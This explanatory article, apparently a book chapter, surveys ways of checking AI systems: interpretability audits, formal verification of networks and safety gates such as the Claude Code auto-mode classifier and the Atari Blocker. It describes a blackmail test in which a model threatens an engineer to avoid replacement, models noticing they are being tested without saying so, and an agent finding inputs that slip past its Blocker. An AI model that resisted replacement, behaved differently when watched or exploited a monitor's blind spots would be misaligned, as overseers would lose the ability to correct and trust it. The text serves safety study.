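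Some evidence comes from natural flaws. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their autoencoder, and its explanations referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The autoencoder helped explain a failure that was already visible. Finding a natural flaw that nobody has noticed is harder, and it is difficult to measure how often auditors succeed because nobody knows how many such flaws exist.

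### When the replacement differs from the network

An auditor who relies on sparse autoencoders or transcoders also needs them to remain accurate on unusual inputs. Ladner and Althoff tested this by paraphrasing sentences and comparing the 20 most active features before and after. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both sets by the number in either. For a GPT-2 autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the index from 1 to 0.27 in the worst layer, so only 8 or 9 of the 20 features stayed the same. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the index fell to 0.05, or about 2 features. The other autoencoders and transcoders they tested, across five model families, had worst-layer values of 0.37 to 0.70 for a single synonym.

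In the main example, a request to "culture a sample" activated four features related to biology. The team searched among activations close to those of near-identical sentences and found one where all four features had dropped out of the top eight. An auditor who relied on those features would have let the request through. However, the search covered combinations of activations, so the one the team found may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

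Despite the paper's title, its formal result doesn't prove that interpretation is impossible. It concerns a way to certify that a replacement is accurate. For a transcoder TC in layer k, the difference from the original is

fₖ(h) = MLPₖ(h) − TCₖ(h).

The proposition covers a box of activations, meaning all h within ε of a given activation in every coordinate. If the algorithm accepts a bound δ, then no coordinate of fₖ(h) exceeds δ in size anywhere in the box. The running time grows in proportion to d² · m, where d is the length of the activation vector and m is the number of features. The same method works for sparse autoencoders, with the original activation in place of the MLP's output.

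The guarantee covers one layer and one box at a time. Ladner and Althoff built their boxes from the activations of sampled paraphrases, so the proof doesn't show that every paraphrase falls inside. To certify a whole network, they would also need each layer's outputs to fit within the next layer's box. This doesn't yet work for GPT-2, where the box in layer 6 was about five times too small.

Where the method did apply, it found large gaps between GPT-2 and its replacements, especially in later layers. Direct attacks also found growing errors in those layers, so loose bounds alone don't explain the gaps. Retraining an autoencoder to account for the verifier's bounds reduced the certified error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proved to stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

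Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-word paraphrases. If the network's computation changes, an accurate replacement should change too. But even a replacement that closely matches the network elsewhere may have too few features to include one for the dangerous behaviour, in which case an auditor would see nothing wrong.

### Written reasoning

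Overseers can also read a model's chain of thought, which takes no special tools. But the chain of thought is part of the model's output, so like other behaviour, it may not reveal what actually influenced the answer. Its monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading it, can decline from one model to the next, as OpenAI reported in September 2026 when it compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

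Interpretability tools can find signs that a model recognises a test even when its output doesn't mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs in Claude Opus 4.6 across 16 evaluations, and marked a transcript as aware if any of 50 sampled tokens had an explanation that referred to testing. More than 5% of transcripts were marked as aware in 10 of the evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) were marked as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

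The result was the opposite in the blackmail test, where the model can avoid being replaced by threatening to expose an engineer's affair. The model mentioned being tested more often than the autoencoder's explanations did, apparently because the 50 tokens usually fell outside the short passage where it said so. Even the explanations for tokens right next to that passage did not mention a test. An auditor who relied only on the autoencoder would have missed what the model had written in plain English.

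## Formal verification: what can be proved about a network

Tests, attacks and interpretability tools can all miss a failure. A certificate is a proof that no input in a stated set causes one. If the hospital had a certificate for its gate covering all questions of up to 200 characters, no such question could get an excessive dose past the gate, however strange the wording. Formal verification can produce certificates for some properties of some networks, but none of those networks is comparable to a modern language model.

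A verifier is a program that searches for certificates. A sound verifier never certifies a false property. A complete verifier, given enough time, also produces either a certificate or a counterexample for every question it accepts. An incomplete verifier, such as the DeepMind method described earlier, may stop without an answer, but it is usually much faster. Complete verifiers often use incomplete methods as steps in a longer search.

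### A proof about two neurons

Many networks consist largely of neurons that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A very small network has one input and two such neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Suppose we want to prove that y ≤ 1.5. This is true because this network computes the absolute value of x, which is at most 1 here. In a network with thousands of neurons, nobody could spot such a shortcut, so a verifier has to work through the layers mechanically.

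The simplest way to bound the output is interval bound propagation, the box method that Kohli and colleagues used in training. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y ≤ 1.5, because it treats the two neurons as independent. The first outputs 1 only when x = 1, and the second only when x = −1, so they can't both output 1 for the same input.

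Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem:

- For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so y ≤ 1.
- For x from 0 to 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so y ≤ 1.

The two halves cover every permitted input, so these two lines are a certificate that anyone can check by hand. This procedure, called branch and bound, bounds the output, splits the problem wherever the bound is too loose, and bounds each part again. It works because ReLU is linear on each side of zero. In a region where every neuron stays on one side of zero, the whole network is a linear function, whose maximum over a box is easy to find.

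The computation grows because each neuron that could be on either side of zero can double the number of cases. With m such neurons there may be 2^m cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. A verifier rarely needs them all, since it can stop splitting a region once the bound there proves the property, so the amount of splitting depends heavily on the margin. The verifier could have proved y ≤ 2.5 without splitting. The property y ≤ 0.9 is false, so a complete verifier would eventually have returned a counterexample such as x = 1.

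Tighter bounds also reduce the number of splits needed. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. In deeper networks, the gaps between such lines and the true curves add up, so the leading verifiers combine linear bounds with splitting. Kohli and colleagues described another refinement, cutting planes, which are extra constraints that remove impossible parts of the box. In the example, they would remove the corner where both neurons output 1.

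No known verification method is efficient in every case. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) classifies several verification problems for ReLU networks as co-NP-complete. A counterexample to a property can be checked quickly once found. But if NP ≠ co-NP, as is widely conjectured, some true properties have no short proof that can be checked quickly.

Looking for a backdoor is harder still, because the verifier must determine whether some trigger makes the network misbehave regardless of the rest of the input. Wurm proves that, for triggers built from a finite set of values, this problem is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Under another standard conjecture, a verifier can't solve it in general with a polynomial number of ordinary robustness checks. These are worst-case results, and many networks are much easier to check.

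### The 2026 competition

The best evidence of what verifiers can do in practice comes from an annual contest, summarised in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and lost none for running out of time.

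α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, won both tracks of the contest. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was third with 2,679.

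The overall percentage depends heavily on the mix of problems, so results for particular networks are more informative:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Best confirmed result | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks | 13,000 each | Rules about the advice given over ranges of five inputs | 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples in 186 problems | 0% |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to a photograph's pixels | 18 proofs in 18 problems | 0% |
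| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 proofs in 200 problems | 38.5% |
| Two sentence classifiers | About 4,000 each | Same verdict throughout a box around a sentence's paraphrases | 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples in 1,080 problems | 0% |

The collision-avoidance networks take in the relative position and motion of two aircraft and advise one of them whether to turn. A typical rule is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. When researchers first tried to check whether the networks follow such rules, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools completed all 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes per check.

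The transformer row leaves out one result. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, with listed times of about a second each. Nobody has confirmed these proofs. ACT gave ten penalised answers on other problems, and the transformer test's designers warn that the test may not expose unsound verifiers, because they removed most images with known counterexamples.

The warning applies more widely because the organisers don't know the right answer to most problems. They can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN had one. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, since many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while real networks run with limited precision. For now, anyone relying on a verifier's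 proof has to trust that its code is correct. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that an independent program can check.

### How far this is from a language model

Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind the AuditBench tests, has about 500 times as many parameters as VGGNet-16 and nearly a million times as many as the vision transformers. Size is only part of the difficulty, because the tools did better on VGGNet-16 than on the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, and these are harder to bound tightly. The designers had already made the two transformers easier to verify by cutting them to two and three layers and simplifying the normalisation step. Both classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

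The choice of inputs matters as much as the architecture. The VGGNet-16 certificates cover only a handful of photographs, and each is limited to small changes to one photograph, ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. They would not apply to a new photograph of the same animal. α,β-CROWN completed 15 of the 18 proofs in less than half a minute each, but took about 18 minutes for each of the other three. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report similarly local results for a 105.8-million-parameter network that plans aircraft logistics, with four proofs and six counterexamples on ten sampled problems.

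The hospital wants a guarantee for every conversation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible questions of 200 tokens, and they don't form a small box around a single example. The assistant also generates its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a verifier would have to follow every answer it might give.

The sentence classifiers in the table are the networks in the competition most like a gate. One of them was trained on a dataset about harmful medical advice. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which the classifier takes as input. The designers generated paraphrases of a sentence, found the smallest box that contained all of their lists, and checked whether the classifier classified every point in the box correctly. It failed this check in 61% of cases, even though the designers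 had used adversarial training on the same boxes.

These boxes have the same weaknesses as those Ladner and Althoff drew around activations. A counterexample may match no real sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. Researchers have attempted such proofs for guardrail classifiers too, the filters that developers put around language models.

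Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but those networks perform worse. Another set of problems in the competition used some of the best image classifiers trained this way. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, one of them labelled 83.5% of images correctly, while ordinary classifiers label well over 95% correctly. α,β-CROWN could certify correct labels for 66.0% of images when each pixel might change by up to 2/255. A similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labelled 57.2% of images correctly, and the verifier could certify 35.5% for changes of that size. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of images, up from 6.6%.

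### When trying every input is a proof

Exhaustive testing also produces a certificate if the inputs are few enough and someone knows the right answer for each. If the hospital's gate received only a dose in whole milligrams, from 1 to 200, and a yes or no for poor kidney function, it would have 400 possible inputs. A program could try them all in under a second and compare each verdict with the limits of 40 and 20.

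Aircraft collision avoidance comes close to this ideal. Designers calculate the best advice for each situation in advance and store it in a table, but the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes and a typical flight computer has about 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can compress the table, but it occasionally gives the wrong advice. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran such networks on every entry in two simplified versions of the table and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong. The resulting system, called a safety net, uses the stored advice if there is any and the network's advice otherwise.

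The networks in the best designs were right on at least 97% of entries, and the stored corrections supplied the correct output for the rest, so the combined system agrees with the table on every entry. It is also smaller than the table, by a factor of almost 1,000 for the horizontal version and more than 10 for the vertical one. Even an inaccurate network would be safe in this sense, but it would need a longer list of corrections.

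The guarantee covers only the points in the table, but real aircraft also fly at distances and angles between them. A network could give the right advice at two neighbouring points and the wrong advice halfway between. An earlier study of safety nets divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check each box as a continuous region. This gives a stronger guarantee for the situations it covers, but the study fixed both aircraft's speeds and used only one value for the time until their closest approach.

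Both kinds of guarantee also assume the table is correct. If its designers misjudged a situation, the safety net will repeat their mistake. The hospital has no such table for free-text questions about medicines, because it has neither a manageable list of inputs nor a correct verdict for each.

### Proving a property that has no formula

In his 2018 post, Christiano thought the specification problem looked more like an unfixable obstacle than network size did. He suggested three ways around it but considered none of them satisfactory alone.

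One option is to use a learned model of the overseer as the specification, though that model may itself have learned the wrong property. It never has to answer patients, so it can be far slower than the assistant. Developers could let it run for a minute on each judgement if this made its judgements more reliable, and a proof that the assistant meets the specification would then extend that reliability to the assistant.

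The competition includes a small version of this idea. One network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools treat the two as a single network and try to prove that the estimate matches the request. The leading tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12. But the joined networks have only five inputs. If the overseer were a slow, elaborate model, the verifier would have to handle a specification larger than the network it was checking.

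Christiano next suggested starting with a small model that people already trust and building up from it. Suppose developers trust a model of one careful clinician answering narrow questions. Many copies of that model could divide a hard question among themselves and act together as a more capable overseer. Developers would train a fast network to match this group, verify it against the group, and then use copies of the new network as the basis for the next round. Every round depends on the first model, which cannot be verified against an earlier one. Christiano hoped that developers could make this first step easier by restricting it to a small range of questions, using a weaker model, or replacing the human with a simple and explicit set of reasoning rules.

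His remaining suggestion doesn't use an explicit specification and starts from the relation between searching and proving. An attacker looks for one input that causes a failure. Proving that no attack can succeed could mean listing every input with evidence that it is safe, but that list would be far too long to write down. Proof methods shorten the proof by giving the attacker more freedom than real inputs allow. In the two-neuron example, interval bounds let the attacker feed x = 1 to the first neuron and x = −1 to the second, which no real input can do, and this gives y = 2. If even this attacker can't break a property, no real attacker can, and the proof is short. Splitting at zero works by removing some of this extra freedom.

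Christiano proposed extending an overseer's judgement to these impossible inputs and then training an attacker to search among them. If the attacker found nothing, that would be statistical evidence rather than a certificate in the usual sense. The difficulty is deciding whether an impossible input counts as a failure. A clinician can judge an answer about painkillers, but not a set of activations that no question could produce. Latent adversarial training avoids this decision by keeping the original label, which works only if the changes to the activations are so small that the label stays correct.

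Shah's objection concerned how long verification would take. Most verification methods depend on being able to check the specification quickly and as often as needed. This is possible in the competition, where a property is usually a few inequalities between numbers. But if each check took a clinician one minute, a million checks would take about eight working years. Christiano replied that a specification somewhat slower than the network should make verification only somewhat slower. Shah was more worried about the number of checks. He expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more checks than training does, and the gap to widen as the environment becomes more complex.

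Christiano wasn't convinced that this holds in general. Verification might add little to the computation needed for training if the task needs most of the network's capacity and the property is easy to satisfy, meaning that any network has a close neighbour that satisfies it. A property with a wide margin is easier to prove, as with y ≤ 2.5 in the example. It is unclear whether "never recommend a dangerous dose" has such a margin, since 20 milligrams can be right for a patient and 21 wrong.

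### Estimating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano later founded, gives up certainty so that its methods can apply more widely. Its researchers want to analyse a network's weights to estimate how often it fails, even if the failure is too rare to appear in any feasible sample.

Suppose the hospital's gate releases a dangerous answer only when two internal checks both fail, and each check fails in one case out of 100,000. A million test cases would reveal about ten failures of each check but almost certainly no case where both fail. If the checks fail independently, the gate's failure rate is about one in 10 billion, while the 3/n bound for a million clean tests can't go below three in a million. The first figure is an estimate and not a proof, since both checks may fail on the same confusing wording. ARC hopes to find such connections in the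 weights and correct the estimate for them.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton published the first experiments in 2024, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and estimated how often each would rank a particular unlikely token first, given random inputs from a fixed distribution. They measured the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running about four billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for most of these tokens to rank first even once in ordinary sampling.

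They compared two approaches. Importance sampling, used here to sample inputs rather than answers, favors inputs that make the rare token more likely. Activation extrapolation uses the model's activations on ordinary inputs to estimate how often they would reach the values that produce the token. One version splits the final activation vector into two parts, assumes that the parts vary independently, and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give more than four billion combinations.

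Both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling was more accurate, but it has to find inputs that cause the failure, so it would miss behaviour triggered by a hash with 80 leading zeros. Activation extrapolation can estimate a probability above zero for a failure without finding an example. Wu and Hilton pointed out that developers could train a network to reduce this estimate, much as Hubinger's scheme penalises failures that the searcher can only describe. Their experiments concerned single tokens, which a program can recognise, whereas recognising a harmful answer would still require a specification of what counts as harmful. The estimates also apply only to the chosen distribution of inputs.

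ARC has since adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same computing power. Its researchers have achieved this for some wide networks with random weights by calculating how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. Training adds structure that these calculations must account for, which has proved difficult even for tiny networks. In January 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of small trained networks for researchers to explain. One has 432 parameters and picks out the second-largest of ten numbers. When ARC released it, it was still an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as well as sampling could.

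## How checking a gate differs from checking a policy

Nobody can yet prove much about a network the size of a chat assistant, so developers can rely partly on checking a gate instead. If the hospital could show that its gate blocks every answer with an excessive dose, what the assistant had learned would matter less. The gate has a much narrower job than the assistant, which is a reason to expect it to be easier to check. But the gate has to catch the assistant's mistakes, and those may be the cases where the gate is also most likely to fail.

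### What the gate has to do

The hospital's gate releases an answer y to a question x if the score g(x, y) is below a threshold t, so its miss rate m and false-alarm rate f are

m = Pr[g(x, y) < t | y is dangerous] and f = Pr[g(x, y) ≥ t | y is harmless].

Both rates depend on the mix of answers used to measure them and on what the gate receives. If a patient mentioned kidney disease six messages ago and the gate reads only the latest question, it can't apply the lower limit.

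Giving a gate more input doesn't always make it work better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate for the company's coding agent, in which a classifier running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks risky commands before they run. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of the agent's tools, because attackers can hide instructions in them. The classifier did worse on real cases when these were included. A version that read only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

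The designers also have to decide what happens after a block. The hospital could show a fixed message, pass the question to a clinician, or have the assistant try again until an answer passes, as Redwood did with its story generator. Retrying changes the odds. Suppose that for one awkward question 99% of the assistant's drafts are dangerous, and the gate misses 1% of dangerous drafts and passes all harmless ones. If the hospital allows only one draft, the patient gets a dangerous answer about 1% of the time. If the assistant retries until a draft passes, the chance is

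0.99 × 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 50%.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) also warns that repeated attempts make a gate more likely to accept a bad candidate. If the gate wrongly accepts each bad candidate with probability α, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one of n is 1 − (1 − α)^n, which is 63% for α = 1% and n = 100. Claude Code limits the number of attempts. The agent learns why the gate denied a command and may look for a safer route, but after three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If no person is available, the process stops.

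A gate can also crash. The software around the hospital's gate must then either release answers unchecked or hold them all back, and holding them back could hurt someone who has just taken too many tablets. Tests of the gate's verdicts don't cover this, so the hospital would have to test the software with the gate switched off.

### Why a gate looks easier to check

A gate's output is easier to check than a policy's. A policy's answer may contain a dangerous dose anywhere in several hundred words, while a gate returns one verdict, which a program can compare with a clinician's label. The property is then a single inequality, g(x, y) ≥ t for every dangerous pair of question x and answer y. But the gate takes both the question and the answer as input, so it has even more possible inputs than the policy, and someone still has to decide which pairs are dangerous.

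Measuring the miss rate also requires dangerous answers, which a good policy rarely writes. By the rule of three, the gate must block about 300 of them without a miss to support a miss rate below 1%. If the assistant writes one dangerous answer in 10,000, clinicians would have to read about 3 million answers to find 300. Developers therefore often invent the dangerous examples. Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to leak data, but had only 52 real actions in which its agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The gate missed 5.7% of the invented attempts and 17% of the real actions. The two sets contain different kinds of danger, so realism may not explain the whole gap. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such actions could also plausibly be from about 8% to 30%.

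Another advantage of a gate is that developers can make it err towards blocking by lowering its threshold, though it will then block more harmless items too. Ziegler told Filan that his team at Redwood had to measure the quality of the filtered stories because otherwise a classifier could call everything unsafe. In Claude Code, a fast first stage with instructions to err towards blocking stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first stage flagged, which reduces the false alarms to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%. A lower threshold also doesn't help much with a dangerous item whose score is close to zero, such as Redwood's passage about exploding eyes.

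A gate also seems less likely than a policy to have a hidden long-term aim. Classifier training usually scores each verdict separately, so it doesn't reward the gate for passing one answer now to bring about something later. This argument was stronger when gates were small networks trained from scratch. Anthropic's gate is a general-purpose language model with a special prompt, so it could keep any unwanted tendencies from its earlier training. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an intermediate case. Its gate began as a general language model with 4 billion parameters and was trained further by reinforcement learning, but the reward depended only on the verdict at hand.

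Finally, developers can repair or replace a gate without retraining the policy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research attacked the gate. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the gate more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the revised gate on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of those the original gate had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared with Anthropic, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

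Replacing the policy is less straightforward. A new policy makes different mistakes, and the gate's old miss rate may not apply to them.

### A blocker trained on human interventions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained a gate to imitate a person. While an agent learned an Atari game from scratch, one of the researchers watched every frame for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher substituted a safe move and the agent received a penalty. They then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to copy these decisions. They chose a threshold that they hoped would let no catastrophe through, and the Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

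For the experiment, the team chose to count it as a catastrophe if the agent moved its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong or shot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. In both games the agent learned to play well without causing a catastrophe. The Pong Blocker was just as reliable with other agents, including one that had earlier received rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

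Without a gate, agents kept causing catastrophes even when they received large penalties for them. In Pong this was apparently because, once an agent avoided the forbidden zone, new experience gradually overwrote what it had learned about the zone. Even after one agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. A gate that stays in place doesn't depend on what the agent remembers.

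The Blocker had problems in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. An agent can score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of that level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. This position was unlike the Blocker's training examples, which is presumably why the Blocker did not block the move. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

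Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is still one death in every 10,000 frames. An agent with no oversight had a rate of 0.005.

Labelling could also become much more expensive. The time a person must spend watching is

(seconds per frame) × (frames per attempted catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed).

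For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 frames × 120 examples, or a little over four hours. The beginner agent attempted a catastrophe every 166 frames, but after it learned to avoid them, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames. Collecting the same 120 examples from the trained agent would take 110 days, because a policy that behaves better produces fewer mistakes to train a gate on.

### Inputs selected to pass

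The Road Runner agent needed no information about the Blocker to learn to get past it. It explored at random, some of its moves got past the Blocker, and the reward made those moves more common. A test in the first few million frames would have been reassuring, because the agent had not yet found the inputs on which the Blocker failed.

This can happen whenever a policy trains against a gate's verdicts. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives subjective ratings of how likely a main system is to exploit the helper networks that developers use to train or check it. The rating is high when the helper's output is the training signal, as with a reward model, and low to medium when the helper only audits the finished system. Even then, some pressure to exploit the helper remains if developers use the audit to decide whether to stop a training run or change its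 settings.

The hospital could reduce this risk by keeping the gate's scores out of the assistant's training, but the assistant would then keep making mistakes it could have learned to avoid from this easily obtained feedback. Withholding the scores also wouldn't stop patients from rewording a question until an answer gets through. A user who makes 100 independent attempts at a gate with a 1% miss rate has the same 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer through as the policy has with 100 candidates.

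### Failing by accident

Redwood's classifier could miss an injury because it wasn't capable enough to understand that someone in the story gets hurt. The failures Redwood feared from a powerful policy, such as hacking into the data centre that runs it and feeding the operators false data, take great skill. Redwood therefore thought these failures should be easy for such a policy to avoid, given the right incentives, because it only has to refrain from causing them.

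To avoid failures, a gate has to recognise the danger in each case, or block whatever it doesn't understand and accept the false alarms. It can't avoid them by refraining from an action. A larger and more capable gate will probably miss fewer dangers, but this is only weak evidence about whether a capable policy would choose to do harm.

Redwood suggested making its task more informative about policies by counting only vividly described injuries and by training the story generator itself, without a separate classifier. A weak generator would then almost never fail, and a capable one would fail only if it understood how to describe an injury and did so anyway.

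Policies also fail by accident, and only their worst failures require competence. But a gate can release the most dangerous answer the policy ever writes through a trivial error in classifying it.

### When both networks fail at once

A dangerous answer reaches a patient only if the assistant writes it and the gate misses it, so

Pr[dangerous answer released] = Pr[policy errs] × Pr[gate misses | policy errs].

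Suppose the assistant gives one dangerous answer in 10,000, and the gate missed 1% of the dangerous answers in its test. Multiplying the two rates gives one dangerous release per million answers. But this assumes the gate's errors are independent of the assistant's, so that the gate misses the assistant's dangerous answers as rarely as it missed those in the test. If it misses 40% of the assistant's dangerous answers, the rate is 40 per million. Over 100 million answers, that is 4,000 dangerous releases instead of 100.

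A shared gap in the training data could easily produce the higher figure. Suppose both networks learned from the guideline without the kidney limit, and about four in ten of the assistant's dangerous answers go to kidney patients. The gate would release nearly all of those answers, even if it caught 99% of the other dangerous ones.

Using another company's model as the gate doesn't guarantee that its errors will differ from the policy's. Several studies have found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models that are individually accurate, and between models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. The overlap between models from the same developer is a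 reason to choose a gate from another company. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models acting as judges, which is closer to a gate's work, and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

Adding gates helps less than multiplying their average miss probabilities would imply. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) lets the miss probability α vary from one wrong answer to another. The chance that a wrong answer passes k gates is then the average of α^k, which is larger than the kth power of the average α. The answers that pass the first gate are mostly those with a high α, so they are harder for the next gate to catch.

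In one of Han's examples, half of all candidate answers are wrong, each gate misses 30% of them on average, and the correlation between two gates' verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. With five gates, 4.7% of the released answers would be wrong, compared with 0.24% if the gates were independent. If no gate ever catches certain errors, adding more gates can't bring the error rate below a fixed floor. At the hospital, a second gate that learned from the same guideline would leave the error rate at about 39 per million.

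Han tested the theory only on simulated data. The theory also simplifies all the similarity between gates to a single number for each answer. But its practical advice doesn't depend much on the details. Developers should measure a gate's miss rate on the policy's own errors, and adding a gate that uses a different source of evidence helps more than adding another copy. For the hospital, such a gate might be a program that looks up the patient's kidney function in the medical records.

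Anthropic has published figures that allow a rough check of whether a gate and human reviewers make errors independently. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers stopped 143 of these commands and the gate blocked 937. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the gate missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those that it blocked. In total, 10.4% of the dangerous commands got past both, compared with the 9.5% expected if their errors were independent. The testers caught too few commands for the difference to be large, perhaps partly because they weren't working on their own projects.

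### Newer blockers for agents

An agent's commands can delete files or send money, so a gate for an agent has to judge each command in light of what came before. StepGuard's training data address a problem the hospital's gate had earlier, when several rules fitted the same labels. Zheng and colleagues had a language model generate tasks in which an agent reaches a risky moment, and then produced safe and unsafe continuations from the same history. They also added harmless tasks that used the same tools, so that the gate couldn't learn to block a tool just because it often appeared in unsafe examples. The hospital could similarly pair one kidney patient's question with two answers, one of 20 milligrams and one of 30.

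After its first round of training, StepGuard blocked far too many harmless actions. The team then gave more weight during reinforcement learning to whichever class, safe or unsafe, StepGuard was judging less accurately. The final version reduced the average success rate of attacks on two benchmarks by 77.3%, so nearly a quarter of the attacks that would have worked without a gate still worked. The agent's performance on ordinary tasks fell by only 2.8 points.

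StepGuard averaged 84.8% accuracy on two sets of individual commands, barely better than the 84.0% of TS-Guard, a gate from *ToolSafe* (2026). Accuracy can hide a gate's failure to catch unsafe commands. A gate designed for chat content was right about 71% of the time on one of the two sets but caught essentially none of the unsafe commands. Most commands in that set were safe, so a gate could get most of them right by letting everything through.

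### Gates derived from a specification

A gate doesn't have to be learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute one, called a shield, from a formal specification and a simplified model of the environment.

Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve, trying to save energy, and must leave the valve in each position for at least three seconds. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out at any time. The specification includes the conditions

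G(level > 0) and G(level < 100),

where G means "at every moment".

A program treats this as a game in which the environment always produces the worst flow that the model allows. It finds every state from which the environment could force a violation, and the shield blocks any move that might lead to such a state. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. From 94 litres, three seconds at 2 litres per second with no outflow would bring the level to 100.

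Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the specification holds regardless of what the agent has learned, and that the shield forbids only moves that could lead to a violation under the model. Both results depend on the model being correct. If a faulty valve lets in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres will overflow the tank, even though the shield is working as designed.

Some shields give the agent a list of safe moves, while others wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. With the second kind, if the agent receives the reward for the replacement move, it may learn to choose the unsafe move, because doing so doesn't reduce its reward. Penalties discourage this but don't guarantee that the agent stops. Developers must therefore keep this kind of gate on after training or replace it with an equally good one.

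Later work extends the approach to physical systems. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a framework that permits only control actions that are proven safe. Existing software can automatically derive the run-time check from the model.

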